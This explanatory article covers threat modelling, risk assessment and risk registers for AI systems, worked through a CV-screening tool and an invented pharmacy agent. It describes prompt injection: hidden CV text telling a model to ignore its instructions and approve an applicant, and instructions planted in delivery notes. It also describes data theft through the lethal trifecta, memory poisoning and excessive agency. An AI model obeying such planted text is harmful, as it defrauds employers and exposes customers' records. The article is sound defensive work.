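# Threat models, risk assessments and risk registers for present and future uses of AI

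## What threat models, risk assessments and risk registers are

Organisations use threat models, risk assessments and risk registers to find out what could go wrong with a system, judge how much it matters and keep track of it. A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm through the system, the steps that would lead to the harm, and the obstacles to it. A risk assessment is the process of identifying risks, estimating their likelihood and severity, and deciding which are acceptable. A risk register is a maintained record of those risks, with a score, controls, an owner and a review date for each. Engineers and managers used all three long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the vocabulary comes from those earlier uses.

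An employer might use a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what text comes next, to score how well each CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate can hide a line of text in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. Security specialists call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no access to the system writes text that the system later treats as an instruction.

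An analyst building a threat model would trace the attack step by step. The candidate hides the text, the software extracts it along with the visible CV, the model follows it, the score rises and a recruiter issues an invitation. The analyst notes beside each step what might stop it, such as a filter that strips out invisible text or a recruiter who reads every shortlisted CV. The threat model should also include ways the tool could go wrong without an attacker, for example by marking down people with gaps in their employment.

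In the risk assessment, the employer estimates how likely each of these paths is and how much harm it could do. Hidden text is easy for a candidate to write, so it is fairly likely, but it usually results only in a wasted interview. Unfair scoring of career breaks is harder to notice and could deny many people fair consideration. The employer might reasonably accept the risk of a wasted interview but refuse to use the system until it has tested for unfair scoring. It then gives each risk a row in the register. The row for hidden instructions might list the text filter and the human reading as controls, name the head of recruitment as owner and set a review for the next quarter.

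### The basic terms

Two definitions of risk are in common use. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), a guideline known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. Safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 define it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Under the ISO 31000 definition, an employer whose only objective is to fill posts cheaply could see little risk in a tool that unfairly rejects good applicants, as long as enough good ones get through. The two definitions differ less if the employer counts applicants among those whose needs its objectives should serve. ISO's companion vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, encourages that reading. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum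 and colleagues, 2026) takes its overall structure from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content, because Guide 51 puts the protection of people first.

A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a capability, a fault or an access permission. Harm is the damage that results. For example, a CV-screening model's tendency to follow instructions written in a CV is a hazard, and the unfair rejection of a good applicant is a harm. A hazard causes harm only through a chain of events, which is why Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* against treating scores on capability tests as measures of risk. In their view, a capability is a source of risk, and its score is only one input to an estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

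Likelihood is the chance that something happens. ISO uses the word more broadly than "probability", to cover a number between 0 and 1, a frequency, or a judgement in words such as "unlikely". Severity is how bad the harm would be. Likelihood and severity together give the level of risk. A control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary, controls do not always have the effect people assume, and residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified. A low residual risk score therefore covers only the identified risks.

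The word "threat" is used less consistently. For Touzet and colleagues, threat modelling usually means risk modelling that deals with an adversary who intends harm, though they note that some sources include threats without an adversary. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. Misuse means using a system in a way its provider did not intend, with or without malice. A manager who feeds staff records into the CV tool to choose people for redundancy is misusing it, even if the manager means well. If the provider could reasonably have expected this, it counts as foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list such uses.

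Past frequency is also a better guide to accidents than to deliberate attacks, because accidents of a given kind often recur at a roughly steady rate, whereas attackers learn. If each of 100 attempts to trick a system had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who starts at 1% and improves after each failure has a higher chance than that. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an analyst who treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the risk of an eventual breach.

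### The order of work

ISO 31000 sets out the usual sequence of steps. It is guidance for any organisation and any kind of risk, and ISO does not offer it for certification. A committee is drafting a third edition to replace the 2018 text.

| Step | What the organisation does | The CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sets the boundaries, the context and the criteria for an acceptable risk | Limits the tool to office posts and decides how much error it will tolerate |
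| Identify | Finds hazards, the events that could follow and their consequences | Lists hidden instructions, unfair scoring and leaks of personal data |
| Analyse | Estimates likelihood and severity | Plants hidden text in test CVs and counts how often the score changes |
| Evaluate | Compares the estimates with the criteria | Accepts an occasional wasted interview, rejects unfair scoring |
| Treat | Avoids, reduces, shares or knowingly retains the risk | Strips invisible text and has a recruiter check a sample of rejections |
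| Review | Checks whether the risks or the controls have changed | Repeats the tests when the supplier updates the model |

Risk assessment in the strict sense covers only identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. The sequence repeats because treating a risk can create new ones. For example, a filter that strips invisible text might garble CVs in unusual formats and lead the employer to reject people unfairly.

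Security teams often work from a shorter list. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, lists four questions. "What are we working on?" corresponds to scope, "What can go wrong?" to identification, "What are we going to do about it?" to treatment, and "Did we do a good enough job?" to the final review. The questions don't cover how likely a threat is or how bad it would be, so a team that finds more threats than it can fix also needs a risk assessment to choose among them and a place to record the choice.

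A risk register lists an organisation's risks, one per row. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a template. Each row has an identifier, a priority, a short description of the scenario, a category, the likelihood, the impact and a rating that combines the last two. It also has the type, cost and description of the response, the risk's owner and its current status. A longer "risk detail record" for each risk holds dates, assumptions and the names of the decision-makers. After responding to a risk, the organisation can assess it again and record the result as residual risk, which is the starting point for the next cycle.

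In the NIST scheme, each important system has its own risk register. The organisation merges these registers and gives senior managers a short list of the most significant risks. Merging lets an executive weigh a software risk against a legal or financial one. But the executive reads one line where the analyst had a whole chain of events, so a mistake in the chain is hard for the executive to spot. Quinn and colleagues advise organisations that are just starting not to wait for a finished register before dealing with obvious problems.

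### Where the tools come from

Much of how software teams practise threat modelling comes from Microsoft. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked every product team to look for six kinds of threat at the design stage, known by their initials as STRIDE: spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiation (users denying what they did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. According to the retrospective *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper appeared in an internal company journal and was not public for more than a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat broadly, as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system, and used "attack" only for the deliberate act of an intruder.

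Numerical risk assessment developed largely in aviation and nuclear power. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard holds or fails. For the CV trick to succeed, the hidden text must reach the model AND the model must follow it AND the recruiter must miss it. If we invent probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% for these steps and assume they are independent, the trick's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. The steps are probably not independent, because a recruiter who sees a high score may read the CV less carefully, which would make the true figure higher.

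The nuclear industry learned early how misleading such numbers can be. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault-tree analysis by 1971. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to use it to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. The resulting study, published in 1975, took three years and cost $3 million. Its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with far more confidence than the data justified. An outside committee that the NRC set up in 1977 praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which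 the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The study's chains of events had proved more reliable than its probabilities, and AI assessors today face a similar shortage of data.

Risk registers come from project and safety management, where managers need a single list of open problems and who is responsible for each. Governments keep them too, such as the UK's National Risk Register, which places dangers from pandemics to cyber attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact, called a risk matrix.

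### Why AI strains them

Conventional software generally responds the same way to the same input, so a control that passes a test today will probably pass it tomorrow. Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that security teams can offer only statistical assurance for such systems. Suppose the employer plants hidden instructions in 200 test CVs and the model ignores all of them. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the employer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1.5%. That could still mean up to 150 failures across 10,000 applications, and the estimate holds only for wordings like those in the test. The engineers can't settle the matter by inspecting the design either. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit a model's internal structure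 to data, and so have no complete blueprint of its logic.

A general-purpose model serves many uses, so the scope of a risk assessment is hard to set. Ziosi and colleagues observe that existing standards for AI risk management mainly address systems built for one task. A model that scores CVs for an employer may also draft contracts and write code, and what it can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it. The company that built the model may know nothing about the employer's recruitment tool, and the employer may know little about how the company trained the model. Each can write a careful risk register and still leave out a risk that arises only when the model is used in that tool.

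The CV trick shows the most basic difference, which is that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. SQL injection looks similar, because an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Web developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never reads a user's input as a command. David C argues that no equivalent exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next fragment of text and has no built-in way to separate an instruction from a document. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark which text is data, and both reduce the risk. Blocking known phrases is less effective, because an attacker can always reword them. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem"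 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

If some injections will always succeed, the assessor's effort shifts from likelihood to severity, which depends on what the system can do after an injection succeeds. A CV tool that only produces a score can waste an interview, but if it can also send offers or open other candidates' files, whoever controls the hidden text may be able to do the same. David C therefore recommends ordinary, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

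Touzet and colleagues note that published risk scenarios for advanced AI mostly cover single domains, such as cyber attacks or the creation of biological weapons. Critics of that emphasis argue that assessing actual uses one at a time does more good than focusing on mass-casualty scenarios, meaning single events, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, that kill or injure very many people. Defenders reply that one such event could outweigh a great many everyday harms, and that no employer's risk register would list it.

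## Building a threat model and a risk register for one AI system

Suppose an online pharmacy wants an AI agent to handle customer service. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write. This one answers questions, reads customers' records and issues refunds of up to £20. The pharmacy rents the model from a supplier, wrote the surrounding software itself and expects about 10,000 conversations a day. The pharmacy and all the figures about it are invented.

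### What the agent is for, and whom it affects

The pharmacy's team starts by writing down the intended use. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software engineers, suggests asking, among other things, who interacts with the system, what data it holds, which legal rules apply and what happens in the real world if it fails. The team writes that the agent tells customers where their parcels are, explains deliveries and returns, repeats approved product information and refunds small sums for lost or damaged items. It also lists uses that are out of scope, including choosing a medicine, setting a dose and deciding whether someone needs a doctor.

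The agent affects more people than those who use it. A child may take a syrup that a parent asked about. A husband's prescriptions may be on the same account as his wife's. Pharmacists will receive the difficult cases that the agent passes on, perhaps more than they can answer. The team lists all of these people, because it is unlikely to register a harm to someone missing from the list.

Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modelling for AI, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, also recommends asking early what the system should never do. The pharmacy decides that its agent must never show one customer another customer's record or tell anyone to change a dose. The team can then leave out any feature that relies on the model always keeping to these limits.

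### Data flows and trust boundaries

Next the team draws a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a proposal for threat modelling of applications built on language models, notes that all such diagrams share four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes, data stores and the flows between them. Here is the pharmacy's diagram in words.

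1. A signed-in customer types a message into the chat window.
2. The pharmacy's application assembles a prompt. It joins its own fixed instructions to the conversation so far, the customer's record and relevant passages from a library of help articles.
3. The application sends the prompt to the supplier's model, which returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a £12 refund.
4. The application carries out the request, sends the result to the model and shows the customer the reply.
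5. The application saves the conversation in a log, which staff read when a customer complains.

The customer's record contains couriers' delivery notes and emails from the customer. People outside the pharmacy wrote this text, and step 2 puts it in the same prompt as the pharmacy's instructions, although it looks like ordinary data on the diagram.

A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, and data that crosses it may need checking. The pharmacy has obvious trust boundaries between the internet and its application, and between itself and its supplier. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* notes that a hosted model has to receive its input in readable form, so customers' health details reach the supplier in that form however well the pharmacy encrypts the connection. The pharmacy therefore depends on the supplier's rules for storing and monitoring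 prompts, and should read them.

Prompt assembly is easier to overlook. Microsoft treats it as a separate security boundary, and adds that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their obvious edges. Another boundary lies between the model's output and the tools. In conventional software, a developer decides in advance the order in which functions run. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) explains that an agent's model selects tools while the system is running, and that the text it has just read can influence the selection. The pharmacy's engineers can't draw one fixed path from message to refund, so they record every tool the model could call and everything each tool could reach.

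### Assets

An asset is something of value that needs protection. The pharmacy's tangible assets include customers' records, the refund money, the help library and the agent's instructions. Its intangible assets include customers' safety, the correctness of the answers and people's trust in the pharmacy. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. It offers no data for this, but the claim is plausible for the pharmacy, where a false refund claim costs at most £20 and a wrong answer about a dose could put a customer in hospital.

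### Applying STRIDE

The team then checks which of STRIDE's six threat categories could apply to each element of the diagram. Microsoft pairs each category with the security property that threats of that kind violate.

| Category | Property at stake | A threat to the pharmacy | A possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone signs in with a stolen password and chats as the customer | A second identity check before the agent opens a record |
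| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters an article in the help library | Only pharmacists can publish, and the system keeps earlier versions |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a refund | A log that links each refund to a conversation |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent shows one customer's medicines to another | The application opens only the signed-in customer's record |
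| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages shuts out real customers and runs up the supplier's bill | A limit on messages per account |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer obtains a refund that only a manager may approve | The refund system checks the amount itself |

In its guide for engineers, Microsoft recommends setting aside at least two hours for such a session and dividing the system into parts if that isn't enough. People usually spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works. Microsoft also recommends inviting testers and product owners alongside security staff. The pharmacy would add a pharmacist and someone from the telephone support team, who know what customers ask.

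Microsoft recommends STRIDE for newcomers who might otherwise miss a whole class of threat, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for thinking like an attacker, which includes questioning the assumptions in the design. The pharmacy's team, for example, has been assuming that delivery notes only describe deliveries, but nothing in the software enforces that.

Agents also fit the categories awkwardly. The security firm Bishop Fox notes in *Taking Maestro in Stride*, its comparison of methods, that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. An analyst who draws the pharmacy's agent as a process will ask whether someone could tamper with it or overload it, but may not ask what it could do to the refund ledger. Bishop Fox suggests treating agents like potential insider threats, much as a firm would consider what a careless or dishonest employee could do. Huang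 (2025) goes further in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* and argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for threats such as poisoned data. That complaint is partly about labels, because a team could file poisoned data under tampering. But a team could use the categories without knowing that a sentence in a delivery note can work as a command, so it also needs a catalogue of past attacks on AI systems.

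### Adding the threats particular to AI

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains one such catalogue, called ATLAS. It records attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they go about it). The entries come from real attacks and from demonstrations by security teams. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (May 2026) reported that a project with sixteen organisations had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with new coverage of agents. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and users can filter the techniques by maturity, so a small team like the pharmacy's can begin with established threats and leave emerging ones for later.

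OWASP instead ranks risks. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (LLM stands for large language model) puts prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, weaknesses in the supply chain, and poisoning of data or models. The other five, in order, are uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of the hidden context that developers supply to a model, flaws in the search technology that retrieves documents for the model, and careless handling of the model's output. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents when drawing up this edition.

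Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to block it, so that few clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, and the two can't be told apart from a public count. The pharmacy can act without knowing which explanation is right. OWASP, like David C, recommends limiting what the model can do once it has followed an instruction it shouldn't, and the same limits help when the model makes a mistake.

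The team takes three threats from these catalogues and applies them to its own diagram.

**Planted instructions.** Delivery notes and customers' emails give outsiders a way to put text in front of the model. OWASP explains in its overview that an attacker needs three things, known as the lethal trifecta, to steal data this way: a route for text into the model, access by the model to sensitive data, and a way for the system to send that data out. The pharmacy's agent needs the first two to do its job, so the team removes the third. The agent gets no tool for sending email, and the chat window displays only plain text, without outside links or images. OWASP's reasoning would let the pharmacy treat data theft as a theoretical threat after these changes, but a planted instruction could still trigger a refund or distort an answer, so the team keeps planted instructions in the threat model.

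**Poisoned data.** Someone could corrupt the model's training data or the help library it consults. Protecting the training data is the supplier's responsibility, so the pharmacy can only ask for evidence of the supplier's precautions and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The pharmacy is responsible for the help library, where one altered article would reach every customer who asked about that product. An agent that remembers past conversations has a further weakness, because corrupted memories can affect its behaviour long afterwards. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), OWASP's separate list of risks for agents, gives memory poisoning its own entry. The pharmacy decides that its agent will start each conversation afresh.

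**Excess permissions.** OWASP calls this excessive agency and moved it from sixth place to third in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine attributes it to too many functions, overly broad permissions and too much autonomy, and the pharmacy's prototype has all three. Its refund tool can also delete ledger entries, because the engineers reused an existing tool. Its database account can open every customer's record, because one broad account was quicker to set up. Nobody reviews a refund before it goes out. The team removes the delete function and has the application restrict each conversation to one customer's record. It keeps refunds automatic, because having a person check every £8 claim would defeat the agent's purpose, but limits the total that can be refunded in a day.

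The engineers also use the lists to find smaller repairs. OWASP advises developers to assume that users could discover the hidden instructions in a prompt, so the engineers move a password for the courier's website out of the agent's instructions and into a protected store.

MAESTRO, a framework Huang proposed in 2025, helps the team see how such weaknesses combine. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability (monitoring), security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other software. In the pharmacy, a planted delivery note would enter through the data layer, influence the model and reach the refund tool through the agent framework. It would also go unnoticed in the monitoring layer if the log recorded each refund but not the text that led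 to it, so the team adds the full prompt to the log.

Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into a scanning tool and ran it on a representative agent with five tools. The scan found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four of the threats looked minor separately, but together they meant that nothing checked a user's input between the chat and the database. This is one scan by the tool's own makers, with no comparison against an analyst using STRIDE, so it shows how the method works but is weak evidence of its value. The tool also generated 204 recommendations for this moderately complex agent, more than a small pharmacy could work through before launch.

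### Mistakes, over-reliance and unplanned uses

So far the team has mostly considered attackers. OWASP says in its overview that it concentrates on manipulation by attackers and leaves ordinary errors and bias to other sources. Its 2026 list is broader and includes misinformation in seventh place. Misinformation is also among the most common problems in the incident data. Most of the pharmacy's customers are honest, and a team that thinks only about attacks will give little attention to what could happen to them. The team therefore goes back through the five steps of the diagram with no attacker in mind.

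The model might simply make a mistake, such as confusing two products with similar names or repeating an outdated article. Microsoft notes that models perform unevenly across languages, dialects and cultures, so the pharmacy couldn't assume from good results in English that the model would work well for customers who write in Polish. STRIDE won't help anyone find these mistakes, because they involve no tampering.

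Other failures come from how people use a correct or nearly correct answer. Microsoft uses the term overreliance for accepting wrong or incomplete output, and attributes it mainly to designs that make errors hard to spot. The pharmacy's chat window carries its logo and a green cross, so a customer could reasonably assume that a pharmacist wrote the reply. Similarly, a support worker who has read fifty accurate summaries of customers' records may stop opening the records. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include misplaced human trust among OWASP's ten risks for agents, but it is not one of the six for which their introduction names an incident. The pharmacy decides to display the relevant leaflet beside each answer so that customers can check the answer against it.

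Customers also use the agent in ways that nobody planned. One asks whether she can take a new tablet with her old ones. Another describes his daughter's fever. A third starts by asking about a parcel and then tells the agent that he no longer wants to live. None of STRIDE's categories covers that last conversation, because the customer is who he says he is, the data stay confidential and the service is running as designed. The team can learn about such uses most easily from the people who answer the pharmacy's telephones, who already hear about the same problems from customers.

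A team won't think of every use, but it can record the ones it could reasonably expect and read a sample of conversations after launch to find others.

### Starting from attacks or from assets

The catalogues encourage a team to take a known attack and ask whether it would work on its system. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue for starting with the system's weaknesses instead. Analysing one attack at a time, they say, means re-examining the whole product for each new attack, and it requires a view into every part of the system, including suppliers' parts. They recommend that a team go through its design once, note how each weakness could affect each AI asset, and write down its assumptions about components it can't inspect. When somebody publishes a new attack, the team then only has to check whether any weakness on its list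 would give an attacker what the attack requires.

The two approaches lead the pharmacy to different threats. If the team starts from the attack "poisoned data", it finds the altered help article. Starting from the asset "correct information about doses", it also finds the out-of-date leaflet, the confused product names, the poor Polish and the customer who misreads a correct answer, none of which involves an attacker. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue for starting from assets because it is more efficient, and they deal with adversaries throughout. For a system that advises the public, the wider coverage is a better reason.

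Attack catalogues are still useful. Microsoft warns in its guide for engineers that many threats are too technical for a team to think of unaided, and nobody at the pharmacy would have guessed from a list of assets that a delivery note could carry a command. An asset-first analysis also misses any asset left off the list. If the team had listed records and money but not customers' safety, it would have protected only the records and the money. It makes sense for the pharmacy to build the threat model around its assets first, then use ATLAS and the OWASP lists to check for gaps.

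Some harms cannot be addressed with either approach at this scale. A customer might try to get the agent to help with a violent plan. The pharmacy can restrict the agent to pharmacy topics, but it cannot judge what the underlying model could contribute to an attack on many people. The model's supplier has to assess that, and the pharmacy can only record in its register that it relies on the supplier to do so.

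### What Microsoft's 2026 guidance changes

Microsoft's AI guidance also advises teams to start with assets, but it departs from the traditional practice of ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this method fails for very large systems, where a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day, and that people often use low likelihood as an excuse to dismiss a severe risk. It recommends using impact to decide how urgently to address a threat, and likelihood to decide what kind of response to use. People can handle rare, severe failures case by case, while frequent failures need automatic controls.

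The pharmacy operates at a far smaller scale. With 10,000 conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about three or four times a year. That would not matter for late parcels but is too often for dangerous doses, so the advice also holds for a small firm's worst harms. It helps less in choosing between threats that could each kill someone, because it ranks them all at the top.

The guidance also treats residual risk as normal in systems whose output varies, and tells teams to limit the damage a failure can do instead of trying to enforce perfect behaviour. Microsoft overstates how far this departs from traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that teams can remove risks completely. Microsoft's own guide for engineers already recommends assuming that attackers will get past some defences, and values partial ones. The real change is that the pharmacy must now expect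 failure from a component that nobody has attacked. Where a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to people, Microsoft advises it to rethink the feature, which is why the pharmacy's agent won't calculate doses.

### Writing the register

The team now enters its threats as rows in the risk register. Its first draft of one row is "Risk: AI gives inaccurate information. Control: monitoring. Owner: IT and clinical teams. Residual risk: low. Review: annually." This is too vague to act on. It doesn't distinguish a wrong delivery date from a wrong dose or specify what will be monitored, and with two teams as owners, each can leave the work to the other.

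To repair it, the team adapts Microsoft's advice to engineers that a well-written threat describes who acts, what conditions they need, what they do and what follows for assets and users. Many of the pharmacy's risks have no attacker, so the team replaces the actor and conditions with a cause. The vague row becomes "Because the help library holds an out-of-date leaflet or the model confuses two products, the agent states a wrong dose, and a customer who takes it for a pharmacist's advice becomes ill." The team can now find a safeguard for each part. A pharmacist can approve changes to the library, the agent can show the leaflet instead of stating a dose, and the chat window can offer a conversation with a pharmacist.

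The five most important rows begin like this.

| Risk | Cause | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked record | The agent's database account can open any record, and its prompts include text that outsiders wrote | A planted instruction, or a mix-up between two customers, puts one person's record into another's chat | A stranger learns which medicines the customer takes, and the customer suffers distress or discrimination |
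| Wrong dosage advice | The help library holds an out-of-date leaflet, or the model confuses two products | The agent states a wrong dose, and the customer takes it for a pharmacist's advice | The customer takes too much or too little and becomes ill |
| Refund fraud | The agent refunds up to £20 on a customer's word that a parcel never came | People make false claims, some of them repeatedly | The pharmacy loses money, and honest customers wait longer if it tightens the rules |
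| Customer in crisis | The chat is open all night, sounds friendly and feels private | A customer mentions thoughts of suicide, and the agent talks about the order or simply keeps chatting | The customer misses a chance of help and may come to serious harm |
| Reordering prescriptions (not yet permitted) | Managers give the agent a reordering tool, although the team assessed it only for questions and refunds | The agent reorders a medicine that a doctor has stopped, or orders for the wrong person | A patient takes the wrong medicine or goes without the right one |

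The rest of each row sets out what the pharmacy is doing about the risk.

| Risk | Controls | Owner | Residual risk | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked record | The application opens only the signed-in customer's record, whatever the model requests. The agent can't send anything outside the chat | Head of customer systems | A thief with a stolen password, or a relative who shares the login, can still see the record | A new data source or tool, a change to the login, or any confirmed leak |
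| Wrong dosage advice | The agent shows the approved leaflet and offers a pharmacist. A pharmacist approves each change to the library. Staff test the agent weekly in every language it serves | Superintendent pharmacist | The agent will sometimes state a dose anyway, and a customer can misread a correct leaflet | The supplier changes the model, a manufacturer changes a leaflet, or one customer reports a wrong dose |
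| Refund fraud | The refund system allows each customer one automatic refund a month and £500 a day in total. Staff handle the rest | Head of finance | People can make small false claims within the limits, and the pharmacy accepts the loss | Automatic refunds pass £6,000 in a month, or anyone proposes a higher limit |
| Customer in crisis | A separate check looks for signs of distress. The chat then shows a message written by clinicians, with emergency and crisis-line numbers, and a trained person takes over | Superintendent pharmacist | The check will miss veiled messages, and some people will leave before anyone joins | Staff find a missed case in their weekly sample, night cover changes, or the supplier changes the model |
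| Reordering prescriptions | The ordering system refuses every request from the agent's account. Nobody may lift the block without a new threat model | Chief operating officer | A software update or a broader staff account could open the same route unnoticed | Anyone proposes a new tool or permission, before development starts |

The superintendent pharmacist is the senior pharmacist accountable for how the company handles medicines. A working register would also need the remaining fields of the NIST template, including the scores.

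Most of these controls sit outside the model, as OWASP advises in its overview. The agent could fail to follow an instruction such as "Never refund more than £20", so the refund system enforces the limit. Enforced limits also let the head of finance work out the worst case. With a cap of £500 a day, automatic refunds, including fraudulent ones, can't cost more than £15,000 in a 30-day month.

The crisis row is the hardest to settle because its control can harm the people it protects. If the check is too sensitive, it will pass customers who write that a delay "is killing me" to trained staff, who will then have less time for anyone in danger. If it is not sensitive enough, it will miss people in danger. The check also makes the pharmacy process and log very private messages. Huang lists leaks through logs and dashboards among the threats to the monitoring layer, so the team marks the log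 as a sensitive store on its diagram and shortens the time it keeps crisis conversations. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a short companion to the 2026 guidance, acknowledges that such controls add complexity, slow the system down and take up staff time.

The last row covers an event that can't yet occur. It is meant to make someone stop and think when the agent's powers grow, so its trigger matters more than its controls. Leath and Huang call the gradual mismatch between a threat model and the system it describes "threat model drift". They blame routine changes, such as a developer adding a tool or rewording the agent's instructions. They propose an automatic check on each proposed code change that shows the developer only the threats the change introduces and blocks the change if any is critical. The pharmacy could do much the same by hand, as long as both managers and engineers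 know the rule. An annual review would be a poor substitute, because if someone gave the agent permission to reorder prescriptions a week after the review, it could order medicines for 51 weeks before anyone assessed the risk.

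## How risks are scored, and what the scores can support

The pharmacy's register still lacks scores. Many organisations score risks with a risk matrix. In the common five-by-five version, the team places likelihood and impact each in one of five bands, numbered 1 to 5, and multiplies the two numbers to get a score between 1 and 25. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* attributes the popularity of such grids to their simplicity.

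The bands need definitions, or two people will use the same number for different things. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the European Food Safety Authority recommends unambiguous definitions, preferably numerical ones. The pharmacy's team chooses the definitions.

| Rating | Likelihood in a year | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below £10,000 |
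| 2 | 1% to 10% | £10,000 to £100,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | £100,000 to £1m |
| 4 | 50% to 90% | £1m to £10m |
| 5 | Above 90% | £10m or more |

The team then scores refund fraud and two sizes of data leak. It counts a loss of £30 for each successful false claim, with £20 for the refund and £10 for staff time. Losses from leaks include compensation, fines and harm to customers. Expected loss is the average yearly loss over a very long run of years.

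| Risk | Estimate for one year | Expected loss a year | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 1,500 false claims, of which 40% succeed, at £30 each | £18,000 | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Leak of some customers' records | 0.5% chance of losing £10m | £50,000 | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| Leak of every customer's record | 0.9% chance of losing £100m | £900,000 | 1 × 5 | 5 |

All of these risks score 5, although the largest expected loss is fifty times the smallest. The score can also miss improvements. If the engineers cut the chance of the full leak from 0.9% to 0.1% a year, the expected loss falls by £800,000 a year, but the score stays at 5.

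### What Cox found in 2008

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such ties are a general feature of risk matrices, because a few bands have to cover risks of very different sizes. Cox called this effect range compression.

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. A reader can be sure from the grid that one risk is larger than another only if every value in its cell exceeds every value in the other's cell, and few pairs of cells meet that condition. On the pharmacy's grid, a risk with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 scores 8 and could have an expected loss of anywhere from £10,000 to £1m a year. A risk that rates 3 on both scales scores 9, but its expected loss could be anywhere from £10,000 to £500,000 a year, so the higher score doesn't show which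 risk is larger.

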